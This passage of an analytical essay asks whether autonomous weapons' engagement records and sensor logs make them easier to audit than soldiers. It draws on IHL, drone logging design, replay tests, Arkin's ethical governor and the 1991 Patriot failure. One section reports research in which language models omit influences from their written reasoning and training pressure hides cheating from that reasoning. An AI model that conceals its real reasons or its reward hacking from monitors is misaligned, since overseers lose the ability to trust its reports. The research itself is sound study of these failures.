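# Engagement logs and sensor recordings as a verification advantage of autonomous weapons over soldiers

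## The claim that machines can be audited and soldiers cannot

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Navies have long used such weapons for defence. The American Phalanx gun, for example, detects, tracks and fires on incoming missiles and aircraft by itself. Offensive versions are newer. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller lists Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh as places where fighters have used weapons with a fully autonomous mode. He adds two drones from the war in Ukraine, the Russian Lancet and the Ukrainian Punisher, but notes that it is unclear whether either has ever attacked without a human supervising it.

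Some defenders of autonomous weapons argue that a machine's actions are easier to investigate than a soldier's, though most of the public dispute concerns whether machines can obey the law of war and whether they should kill people at all. A machine can store what its sensors picked up and what it then did, so investigators can review each killing. A soldier who fires in an alley often leaves them with a body and the soldier's own account. Christof Heyns (2013) made this argument to the UN Human Rights Council in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, writing that programmers can make robots leave a "digital trail", which might open their actions to better scrutiny than soldiers' actions often get.

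An engagement is one use of force against one target, from detection to effect. The engagement record is everything the weapon and its operators store about it: sensor data, the system's outputs, its settings, the commands it received and the times of each. An after-action audit is a later review of whether the engagement was right, based on the record and other evidence.

### The rules an audit would apply

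"Right" here means, at a minimum, lawful under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict. Three of its rules matter most for a single attack.

Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects. It also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Heyns's example of a hard case is distinguishing a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes.

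Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Levelling a full apartment block to kill one sniper would almost certainly break this rule. Whether an attack breaks the rule depends on the harm expected when it is launched. Heller describes a case in which a soldier fires a missile at an ammunition depot with a few civilians nearby. If dozens more arrive while the missile is in the air, the soldier has committed no war crime, however many people die.

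Precautions are the steps an attacker must take, where feasible, to check the target and spare civilians. If a crew could wait ten minutes for a school bus to pass without harming the mission, it must wait. Machines may be better at taking precautions in some situations. Heyns points out that a frightened soldier may immediately shoot at an unknown figure, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only after the figure had shot at it.

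An auditor therefore needs to know what the attacker knew and could have done before the attack, as well as who died. Compliance with the rules on proportionality and precautions depends on those facts, and lawyers judge it by the standard of a reasonable commander in the same position.

### The case for the digital trail

The argument is strongest when it starts from how poorly armies track their own soldiers' conduct. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wants to build weapons that obey IHL better than people do. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he cites a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's Office on soldiers and marines deployed in Iraq. In that report, 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Just under 10% said that their unit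 modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission. These questionnaire answers suggest that any review system that relies on soldiers reporting their comrades will miss much misconduct, though they do not show how many unlawful killings went unreported.

A weapon has no comrades to protect and no court martial to fear. If its designers build it to log every engagement, the log exists whether or not anyone complains. (The people who hold the log may have plenty to fear, which becomes important later in the argument.)

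Heyns turned this into a proposal. Among several new ways of establishing legal responsibility, he suggested that states might have to fit recording devices to autonomous weapons as a condition of using them, and review all footage after every lethal use, "regardless of the status of the individual killed". The last condition matters because an inquiry that starts from complaints covers people whom somebody has already identified as civilians. A review of every death would also cover people whom the army had counted as fighters, some of them perhaps wrongly, and would give a total number of lethal engagements with which to compare the bad ones. It would still leave out attacks that only wounded people or that missed.

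In the same report, Heyns called for national moratoria on testing, producing and using these weapons. He placed the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy them, adding that "considerable proof will be required". If they must supply that proof, engagement records are an obvious source.

Heyns cites little evidence for the idea, though. His sentence about the digital trail has no footnote. He supports his proposal on recorders by citing page 7 of *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*, a 2011 law review article by Marchant, Allenby and colleagues. That article runs from page 272 to page 315. Its seventh page describes armed ground robots, and the article never proposes fitting recorders or reviewing footage. Heyns may have worked from a draft with different page numbers.

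The nearest passage is on page 280, the last in a list of six reasons why autonomous robots might one day behave better than soldiers. Marchant and colleagues write that robots in a team of humans and machines could independently monitor the ethical conduct of all parties and report any infractions they observed, and that their presence alone might lead people to commit fewer. The article credits the list to a 2009 book by Arkin, who is also one of the article's eleven authors, and the item on monitoring appears almost word for word in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy*.

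Arkin describes robots that monitor everyone, including soldiers, while Heyns describes a robot that records its own actions. These claims are in tension, because a robot that can record the squad beside it makes those soldiers easier to audit too, at least while it is near, which reduces the machine's advantage over them. Arkin also words his claim cautiously. He writes that the robots have a "potential capability" and that their presence "might possibly" reduce infractions, and he cites no trial in support.

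So neither passage relies on evidence that recording an autonomous weapon's engagements has ever exposed a wrongful attack. This doesn't refute the argument, since a computer can plausibly keep a log, but it leaves open how the log would be useful.

### Blame, repair and comparison

An autonomous weapon's logs and recordings could serve at least three purposes, which require very different amounts of evidence. Defenders of these records tend to speak of "accountability" or "scrutiny" in general rather than saying which purpose they mean.

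One purpose of an audit is to blame a person, and a single well-documented engagement can be enough for that. When someone deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to commit a war crime, Heller finds it hard to imagine that the machine would hold no trace of the order or the programming. He adds that an operator who kept using a weapon after learning that it had behaved unpredictably could hardly claim ignorance, and records of earlier engagements would help show what the operator had learned.

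Even a perfect recording of an attack cannot lead to a conviction unless a person responsible for it had a guilty state of mind. *Human Rights and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Australian Human Rights Commission, 2023) records that a group of states meeting under the UN convention on conventional weapons agreed in 2019 that accountability cannot pass to machines. Human Rights Watch (2015) argued that commanders would escape liability in most cases, because they are responsible only if they knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it, and a robot cannot form the intent that a crime requires. Heller replies that soldiers who kill civilians by honest mistake also escape conviction.

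Engineers can also use the records to correct the system. Heller imagines an autonomous weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. An engineer who found that error in the record could retrain the software or restrict where the weapon operates, whether the error had occurred once or fifty times. The set of records can be partial and unrepresentative for this purpose, as long as the failures in it are real, and outsiders do not need to see it.

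The most ambitious purpose is to verify performance parity, meaning that machines make wrongful attacks no more often than soldiers would in the same situations. According to Heyns, proponents of autonomous weapons say they should be judged against the conduct of the humans who would otherwise make the decisions, which he remarks "is not always a very high standard". Arkin goes further and aims for machines that outperform soldiers "under comparable circumstances". Heller's whole defence rests on the same comparison. He concedes that autonomous weapons will make errors for which no one is responsible, but argues that what matters is whether they will make them more often than human soldiers do.

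Parity between machines and soldiers is a claim about rates, so it is much harder to establish than guilt or a software fault. An auditor has to know how many engagements each side carried out and how many were wrongful, including those nobody reported. The detection rate, meaning the share of wrongful attacks that an audit discovers, can differ between the two sides, and that difference can reverse the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that machines and soldiers each carry out 1,000 engagements in similar conditions, and that 20 of the machines' attacks and 40 of the soldiers' are wrongful. If a review of recordings finds 16 of the 20, while complaints and confessions reveal only 10 of the 40, the machines look worse despite committing half as many wrongful attacks. If an army loses or withholds most of the machines' files, machines that err more often than soldiers can look safer.

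It is also hard to compare autonomous weapons with soldiers "in the same situations". Heyns expected armies to give the weapons separate tasks at first, suited to their abilities. He thought such a weapon might comply with IHL on a traditional battlefield if it only returned fire, but might fail where fighters and civilians dress alike. A low error rate on the traditional battlefield would be weak evidence of how the weapon compares with infantry in a city.

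A comparison of soldiers and machines also needs to use the same definition of "wrongful" for both. On Heller's account, a drone operator who kills mourners at a funeral, honestly believing them to be Taliban fighters, is not guilty of a war crime. An auditor who counts only crimes should therefore exclude both that attack and the same error by a machine, while one who counts civilians killed by misidentification should include both.

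### Who accepts the argument

Few writers defend the full version of the claim, in which records prove that autonomous weapons perform as well as soldiers. Heller's position comes closest to depending on it. He thinks humans should certify an autonomous weapon before a mission instead of trying to control it during one, and that certification includes making sure the weapon can do the job at least as well as human soldiers. He also expects the people who activate it to have time to check how reliably it worked on earlier missions, and engagement records are the natural source for that check. Yet his article mentions logs only briefly, mostly in a footnote quoting a 2022 study by Marta Bo, Laura Bruun and Vincent Boulanin. They list digital trails and logs among the features that could help an investigation, but concede in the same sentence that these advantages "may not be unique" to autonomous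 weapons.

Others doubt that much could be learned from the record. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots argues that there will be little or no clarity about why an autonomous weapon made a particular decision, and that after a bad attack it will be difficult to tell a malfunction from enemy tampering. A participant more at ease with the technology, in a debate reported by AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, called the ability to audit automated decisions both a requirement and a general challenge.

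Schwarz and Renic, a political theorist and an ethicist of war, replied to Heller in 2025. Their essay is not about logs, but parts of it bear on what logs could prove. They object to his assumption that anyone could easily determine the drawbacks and benefits of these weapons, and they examine his evidence on machine accuracy. One figure, 94.78% accuracy in recognising objects, comes from a company's own material. Another, nearly 95% for spotting weapons, comes from a promotional video for a detector meant for shopping malls and hotels. This objection undermines claims of parity made before deployment, but it also makes good records from the field more valuable, because they would be among the few ways to check such claims.

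Their deeper objection is that machines and humans are too unlike for anyone to judge them by the same standard of effectiveness. Heyns had a related worry, that it may be inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill even if it saves lives on average. No engagement record could answer that. The audit argument can only help people who already think that error rates matter, and for them it has to get through five steps:

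1. Capture. The weapon has to record the data that an auditor will need, at the moment of the attack.
2. Survival and integrity. The data has to outlast the engagement, and nobody may alter it unnoticed.
3. Bearing on the truth. The record has to help establish whether the target was the right one. That means checking it against ground truth: what the target in fact was and who was in fact harmed, established independently of the weapon's own sensors.
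4. Fair comparison. There have to be figures for soldiers in similar situations, gathered with a known detection rate and the same definition of a wrongful attack.
5. Independent access. Someone other than the army that fired the weapon, or the company that built it, has to be able to examine the records.

Verifying parity requires all five steps. A prosecutor does not need the comparison with soldiers, and a manufacturer can repair a fault without giving outsiders access to the files, so a record may be useful for assigning blame or making repairs even if it cannot verify parity. Engineers have the least influence over independent access. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons. Heyns observed that states conduct these reviews internally and in good faith, and that nobody can oblige them to disclose the outcome.

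## What an autonomous weapon can record, and what the record explains

Engineers have more control over recording than over any later step, because they choose what the weapon stores. Those choices limit the questions an auditor can answer afterwards.

### One engagement, layer by layer

Suppose an army sends an armed drone to circle over a road and destroy military trucks. After 29 minutes it fires a missile at one. The engagement record might contain these entries, all invented:

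| Layer | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sensor data | Colour and thermal video; the drone's position, height and speed |
| Detections and tracks | Object 17, a vehicle, followed for 41 seconds. Object 22, a person 15 metres from it, followed for 3 seconds and lost at 14:30:45 |
| Classification scores | Object 17: military truck 0.91, civilian truck 0.07, bus 0.02 |
| Release rule | Fire if "military truck" scores at least 0.85 for 20 frames in a row and the software is tracking no person within 40 metres |
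| Software and model version | Detector 4.2, installed nine days earlier |
| Mission limits | Military trucks only, inside a marked area, from 14:00 to 15:00; set by a named officer |
| Commands | Activation; later, an order to abort |
| Times | Activation 14:02:08 and abort order 14:31:07 by the operator's console; missile launch 14:31:08 by the drone's clock |

The sensor data matter most, because every later layer contains only what the software detected. If two children were standing beside the truck and the detector missed them, they appear only in the video. Without it, an auditor would read only about a truck. The video also helps an auditor judge whether the attacker took adequate precautions. If a red crescent was visible on the truck's side for ten seconds, a careful attacker could have seen it, regardless of how the software classified it.

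Detections are the objects the software picks out in one frame, and a track links the detections it attributes to the same object across successive frames. Tracking software sometimes confuses two vehicles that pass each other, so an auditor needs the tracks to check that the drone hit the same truck it had classified. In this case the tracks also show that the drone detected a person near the truck and lost him 23 seconds before it fired, perhaps because he had walked behind the truck.

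The scores show how close the decision was. If the drone stored only the winning label, nobody could tell a score of 0.91 from one of 0.86, or see which label came second. (Whether a score of 0.91 means that the software is right 91% of the time is a separate matter.)

However, an auditor can't interpret the score without the release rule. The drone followed its rule here, because the score was high enough and the software was no longer tracking anyone nearby. If the man was still behind the truck, the fault lies in the rule, which treats a person the software has lost track of as absent. Without a copy of the rule, an auditor might think a bug made the drone fire when it should have held back, and trace the fault to the programmers instead of whoever approved the rule.

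Engineers can use the version number to identify which other engagements to check. If the update nine days earlier caused an error, every drone with detector 4.2 may have made the same error since then.

Mission limits and commands record who restricted the drone to military trucks, who drew the boundary and who switched the drone on. Without these records, if an officer drew the boundary around the wrong road, the error would look like the machine's. But the records leave out much of what a lawyer needs. The officer may have read a report that civilians never used the road, and that report is probably in a headquarters file, along with any estimate of the military value of destroying the truck. Auditors need such files to assess proportionality, because the legal test depends on what the attacker expected.

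The console's and drone's clocks must be synchronized for their logs to show the order of events. Suppose the console logs an abort order one second before the drone logs a launch. If the clocks could be two seconds apart, an auditor can't tell which came first. Even if the clocks match, the auditor needs to know when the order reached the drone to tell whether the drone failed to act on it or the radio link delivered it late.

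### The cost of keeping the video

Video takes up far more space than the other layers. An uncompressed colour frame of 1920×1080 pixels, at three bytes per pixel, is 6.2 megabytes. At 30 frames a second, that is about 187 megabytes a second, or 336 gigabytes for 30 minutes. Compressed to 5 megabits a second, a common rate for streamed high-definition video, the same footage takes up about 1.1 gigabytes, roughly 300 times less.

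Compression software saves that space by discarding detail that people barely notice and by storing most frames as changes from their neighbours. This alters the pixel values from which a neural network computes its score. Suppose a distant truck, covering only a few hundred pixels, scores 0.86 on the original frames and 0.84 on the compressed copy. A system with a threshold of 0.85 would fire in flight but hold back in the rerun. The auditor then can't tell whether compression or some other problem with the rerun caused the difference.

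A weapon that analyses compressed video avoids this problem if it stores the same stream it analysed. Otherwise, engineers could keep the whole flight in compressed form and only the last part at full quality. The last ten seconds of uncompressed video would take up only 1.9 gigabytes, but in the invented engagement they would not show the man whom the software lost 23 seconds before the launch. The last minute would take up 11.2 gigabytes and include him.

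So storing one camera's video is a manageable expense, but transmitting it is harder. Sending uncompressed video while the drone flies would need a link of about 1.5 gigabits a second. If the weapon destroys itself on impact, the only data left is what it has already sent or what survives the explosion.

### Rerunning the attack

Engineers can replay an engagement by running the same software on the same inputs if the record is good enough. They need the exact model, including the code that resizes each frame before the network processes it and the code that tracks objects afterwards. They also need every setting and the inputs as the software received them, with gaps wherever a busy processor skipped a frame. Timing matters because a tracker's output depends on earlier frames, and because a late position reading can make the software place a truck on the wrong side of a boundary. If the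 model makes random choices, the record must include the seed, the number from which the computer generates them. The chip can also matter, because computers round their results and another chip may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the total.

It makes sense to rerun the engagement unchanged first. If the replay reproduces the logged scores, engineers can change one input at a time. They might paint out a roof rack and see the score for "military truck" fall from 0.91 to 0.40. They would then know that the drone wouldn't have fired on those frames without the roof rack, which they couldn't have learned from reading the original log.

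Self-driving car researchers already run such tests. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo et al., 2026) examined Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes out some reasoning and plans the next 6.4 seconds of driving. The researchers built pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the lane. With the obstacle present, 58.1% of the planned paths hit it.

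The model's cameras had picked up the obstacle. A simple decoder, which the researchers applied to the model's internal image data, could distinguish scenes with an obstacle from empty ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.998 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But this information had too little effect on the plan. To find out what did affect it, the researchers removed one input at a time from 120 real driving clips. Removing the car's recent motion shifted the plan along the road about ten times as far as blanking out the cameras did.

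The researchers also measured how much the results varied without any edits. In a more realistic simulator, the model drove 18 scenes without a collision, then crashed in 13 of them after they added an obstacle. A second run of the unedited scenes produced no comparable change. An audit needs the same kind of control, because otherwise auditors may attribute a difference to an edit when it would have appeared anyway.

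For weapons, the study implies that a log entry such as "person detected" proves only that the software registered a person, not that the detection affected the attack. If a written rule then checks the list of tracked people before firing, anyone can read in the code how the detection affected the attack. If a single network goes straight from images to action, the detection may have had almost no effect, and only a test with altered inputs will show whether it did.

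Replaying ordinary recordings would probably not have exposed the fault in the driving model. Cercola and colleagues also ran the model on 273 moments from real drives with a stationary object ahead, and only 2.5% of its planned paths touched the object. Most of the objects were cars parked at the kerb, and none required the driver to brake. An army that replays only uneventful missions could likewise miss a fault in its weapons.

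Replay can mislead in other ways. If two features of a truck are each enough to trigger an attack, removing either one alone changes nothing, and an engineer may wrongly conclude that neither mattered. A recording contains only what the drone's sensors picked up along the path it took. If an edit to the recording would have made the drone turn left, engineers have to simulate everything after the turn, and their conclusion depends on how accurate the simulation is.

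The edits also have to be convincing. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, removed objects from driving footage along with their shadows and reflections. They discarded any edit that left a clue, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail lights.

### Rules that can serve as reasons

Critics of autonomous weapons often argue that nobody can find out why they attack. Human Rights Watch, in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), writes that it is currently impossible to interrogate and document the steps behind the decisions of deep-learning systems, meaning neural networks that learn from large numbers of examples. Taken literally, this is too strong. Engineers can store every calculation a network makes, and the driving study interrogated a network quite successfully by changing its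 inputs. But a list of calculations isn't an explanation that a lawyer could use, and a replay comes too late for an operator who had to predict what the weapon would do. (It may help the next operator, who will have less excuse if the army passes on the result.)

Ronald Arkin's design avoids part of this problem. His final report to the US Army Research Office, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), lists accountability built in from the start among the project's aims. His group developed two components that would produce unusually readable records.

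One is the "ethical governor", which sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out. It works in four steps:

1. It turns sensor data and mission information into plain assertions, such as "target is within the kill zone" or "target is near a cultural landmark".
2. It compares them with a list of prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
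3. It checks that at least one of the mission's orders requires an attack. Permission alone isn't enough.
4. It searches through the available weapons and release positions for the one that should cause the least harm, and blocks the attack if even that harm exceeds a limit. The limit rises with the military importance of the target.

Each rule has a written description, a source and a logical form that the computer can evaluate. In one simulated test, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery inside the area where it was allowed to attack. The governor blocked the attack and reported which prohibition applied.

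A log of that refusal would contain a reason in the ordinary sense, namely that the drone did not fire because the target was near a cultural landmark. A lawyer could dispute whether a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, or whether the target was too close to it. The logged reason is also certain to be the actual reason, because this prohibition would not have blocked the attack if the assertion about the landmark had been false.

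An auditor could challenge the limit on harm in the same way. In the prototype, a target of importance 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 justified low collateral damage but not medium. These values were hypothetical, and a table with a few rows is a crude version of proportionality. Still, the auditor could ask who rated the target a 2 and whether anyone should have approved the table.

The other component records what people accepted. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe a "responsibility advisor" that takes an operator through a series of screens before a mission. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training, then chooses a mission that a commander has approved. The screens present the obligations to use force one at a time, followed by any prohibitions that have changed since the training. The operator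 has to acknowledge every one and then type their name to accept responsibility.

In this design, one operator can stop an attack at once without giving a reason, but it takes two authorised people to make the weapon fire when the governor has blocked an attack. They must go through each rule that the attack would violate. The system then logs the override and reports it to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wiser to leave out the option of overriding a block.

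An override in this design reverses the governor's setting. A final value of "may fire" can therefore mean either that the governor allowed the attack and nobody intervened, or that the governor forbade it and people overruled it. A record of only the final value would not show who was responsible for the shot.

Arkin's group tested very little of this. For the advisor, an experimenter played a naive user in two scenarios, and the software displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. This suggests that the screens worked, but the group didn't test whether operators would understand what they accepted, or would click through it without reading after many missions. The group said that further experiments would examine whether the advisor made people follow the law more closely.

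A larger difficulty is that something has to decide that the target is a combatant before the governor can apply any rule. The design assumes a perception system that labels each object and attaches a measure of certainty, which the governor compares with a threshold. The developers called accurate identification a "major assumption" of their research.

In a modern weapon, a neural network would most likely supply that label. Every reason in the log would then depend on a number that the log does not explain. Arkin and colleagues recognized this limit. They wrote that a robot's beliefs could be known and perhaps inspected, but added that they were "not including learning robots".

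### Explaining a neural network's score

A network calculates a score of 0.91 by multiplying pixel values by millions of numbers it learned during training and adding the results. None of these numbers stands for "carries a weapon" or "wears a uniform" the way a line in Arkin's rules does. Storing them all makes it possible for an auditor to replay the calculation, but doesn't explain the score.

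Engineers have tried to extract reasons from neural networks with saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the output most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested such maps by replacing what trained image classifiers had learned with random numbers, layer by layer. A map that reflects the network's learning should then change drastically. Some methods passed, but others, including guided backpropagation, kept producing much the same picture, with objects outlined as a simple edge detector would outline them. An auditor who saw a rifle highlighted on such a map might think the network had responded to it, when the map highlighted the rifle only because it has sharp edges.

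Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that several popular attribution methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a network would respond to a changed input. They found that running the model repeatedly on suitably changed inputs can work better. That is a good argument for funding records that allow a replay before funding software that maps which inputs influenced the network's output.

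### Reasons written by language models

Some AI systems write out their reasoning in words, which looks much closer to what an auditor wants. This is relevant only when a language model is used in targeting, such as to describe a scene or assess whether to attack. A Phalanx gun produces no written reasoning, and neither does a drone that compares a detector's score with a threshold.

Where such a model is involved, its reasoning may not be faithful, meaning that it may omit factors that influenced the output. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with added hints pointing to a particular answer. Among the 10,276 cases in which a hint changed a model's choice, the share in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Earlier tests of two models from 2025 found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet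 and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

The usefulness of the record depends heavily on what the system stores. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. An army that kept only the final answers would lose most of the useful evidence.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and that for one type of hint the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, more basically, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and that a model may also mention a hint that had no influence on it. Its experiments used small models, with three to eight billion parameters. Responding to a hint in an exam question is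 also very different from assessing a man beside a truck, so none of these percentages can be used as a measure of a targeting model's faithfulness.

Driving models are closer to autonomous weapons, because they write a reason and then act. Manalu and colleagues tested four of them by changing the written reasoning, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and having the model plan again from the same images. Because a model might react to any change of wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. Reversing the meaning changed the planned path much less than blanking out the cameras did.

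Cercola and colleagues found a similar gap when they turned a stopped vehicle sideways in a simulated lane. The share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned travel distance changed by only 0.41 metres. They treated this only as supporting evidence because turning the vehicle also changes the image.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a study of robots, argues that agreement between a system's stated reasoning and its action is necessary but not sufficient to show that the reasoning is faithful. Suppose a drone's log reads "armed man, attack" and the drone attacks. The log matches the action, but the drone might have attacked anyone on that road at that hour. To find out, an auditor would have to replay the engagement with the man's weapon removed from the image.

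Training can also make written reasoning less informative. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed an existing small run, which was not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. During the run, words associated with cheating became 61% rarer, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of cheats not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant after Google hid the reasoning from the training process. This suggests that the pressure caused the decline.

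The same could happen to a weapon. If developers reward a targeting model for reasoning that sounds lawful, its reasoning may sound more lawful while its attacks stay the same. An auditor would therefore want to know how the developers trained the model, which engagement records don't show.

Armies that buy a commercial model can't yet rely on its maker to show whether the model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its output. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a review of what AI companies publish, found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests for this faithfulness. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently. The review also cites a study in which Mayne and colleagues, working outside the companies, tested 18 leading models, so an army could commission a similar test on targeting scenes before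 it buys.

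## Whether the record survives and stays unaltered

An engagement record can help an auditor only if it still exists when the audit begins, which may be years after the attack. The army can lose the record within seconds to an explosion or a jammed radio link. Even if the record reaches an archive, staff can lose, delete or change it.

### Weapons that destroy their own memory

Armies are adding autonomy to drones, many of which attack by flying into the target and exploding. The explosion usually destroys the memory that holds the drone's recordings. Airliner flight recorders can survive a crash, but their armoured cases are heavy for a small drone and aren't required to withstand a warhead exploding beside them.

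A weapon that destroys itself in an attack can transmit its record before impact, but only if its radio link works. The physicist Jürgen Altmann suggests in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that such a weapon should send its pre-attack data to the control station immediately, but he is writing about remotely controlled weapons, which need a link anyway. Altmann thinks armies' strongest motive for autonomy is speed, because an autonomous weapon doesn't have to wait for a signal to travel or for a person to decide. Armies also want weapons that can operate where the link fails. In Ukraine, where both sides jam each other's drones, developers have added software that lets a drone complete its attack after it loses contact with its operator, but a drone that has lost contact can't send its record.

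A weak link may still carry part of the record. One minute of compressed video at 5 megabits a second is about 37 megabytes, which would take 50 minutes to send at 100 kilobits a second. A 20-kilobyte text log of the scores, settings and commands would take less than two seconds. So the army might receive the log without the video, and the log would leave out anyone the detector had missed. The last few seconds before impact are the hardest to save because the drone has almost no time left to send them.

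A second drone could film the attack and fly home, or nearby drones could relay the data over short links, which are harder to jam. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam and which can carry full video until impact. However, an operator can also steer the drone through the cable, so the drone needs autonomy less.

The enemy may pick up a drone that crashes without exploding. The drone's memory might reveal where it took off, what it was looking for and how its software recognises targets, so an army has a good reason to make a downed drone erase everything. But the army could keep most of the record secret without erasing it, by having the drone encrypt its data with a key that can't decrypt it. The key that decrypts the data would stay at headquarters, so a captor couldn't read the data. The drone could still erase its targeting software, since the army has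 other copies.

Records lost in these ways would not be a random sample, which matters for comparing machines with soldiers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army's drones make 1,000 attacks and records survive from 700 of them, of which 14 attacks (2%) were wrongful. The other 300 attacks took place under heavy jamming, which also disrupted satellite navigation, and 24 of those (8%) were wrongful. The true rate is then 38 in 1,000, or 3.8%, nearly twice the rate in the surviving records.

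### The Patriot batteries of 1991

Larger weapons have room for a recorder, but armies don't always use one. The Patriot, an American air defence system that can fire automatically, uses a radar and computer on the ground to track incoming missiles and guide interceptors towards them. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot batteries in Saudi Arabia and Israel tried to shoot down Iraqi Scud missiles.

In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office, which audited government programmes for Congress, investigated a failure of the Patriot system. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder. American commanders chose not to connect the available portable recorders because they believed the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did use recorders and passed the data to the US Army.

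Those data exposed a fault in the Patriot's timekeeping. Its clock counted tenths of a second from the last restart, and the computer converted this count into seconds to predict where a Scud would appear next. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact form in decimals. The computer kept only 24 bits, so it lost about a ten-millionth of a second on every tick. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error came to a third of a second. A Scud travels almost 700 metres in that time, as GAO's figures show:

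| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the area searched (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

On 11 February 1991 the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours of running. The system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. Since the shift grew in proportion to running time, anyone with both figures could have calculated a limit of about 20 hours. Army officials didn't do the calculation, because they assumed that crews never ran the system that long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and five days later warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant.

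On 25 February a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours when it failed to track a Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software arrived the next day. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

This case supports the claim that records help engineers make repairs. A few recorders on batteries that another country controlled were enough to reveal a fault that also affected American batteries. But the Army had the evidence two weeks before the deaths and did not interpret it correctly in time.

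The Army was much less able to establish how many Scuds the Patriots had destroyed. In December 1991 it claimed success against more than 80% of the Scuds it had engaged in Saudi Arabia and more than 50% in Israel. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992), written for the Congressional Research Service, examined the evidence behind these claims. Crews could print an engagement's radar data only by pressing a button at the right moment during a missile attack. Hildreth found such printouts for only about a fifth of the warheads the Army said it had destroyed.

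The Army filled many of the gaps with people's accounts. One of its main sources was a spreadsheet that an officer had compiled from telephone calls to keep up with events. Richard Davis of the GAO told Congress in *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) that in several instances Patriot operators had reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. The other main source was a draft study of damage on the ground. A single engineer had spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia for the study, visiting sites days or weeks after the impacts. By then, people had often filled the craters and removed the debris.

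The Army later lowered its claims, saying it had high confidence that Patriots had destroyed 25% of the warheads they engaged. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (September 1992) found strong evidence of success in only about 9% of engagements and weaker evidence in another 16%.

More recorders would probably have narrowed this dispute without settling it. The Patriot's computer logged a "probable kill" when an interceptor exploded near where the target should have been. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*, it could log one even when the explosion was six times too far away to be effective. Television footage was also disputed as evidence, because a Scud could travel 35 metres between frames. Still, Hildreth gives a good example of the value of hard data. After the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner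 in 1988, the ship's radar tapes proved officers wrong about whether the airliner had been climbing or descending.

The commanders' fear about the portable recorders is likely to recur with autonomous weapons, because a commander who thinks a recorder might crash the targeting computer has a strong reason to unplug it. Developers would need to build the recorder in from the start and test the whole system with it running.

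### Files that go missing in an archive

A record that survives the mission can still be lost from an archive. On the night of 2–3 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in the Iraqi city of Hawija, and at least 70 civilians died. The next morning a Dutch F-16 flew over the site and filmed the damage for 4 minutes and 25 seconds.

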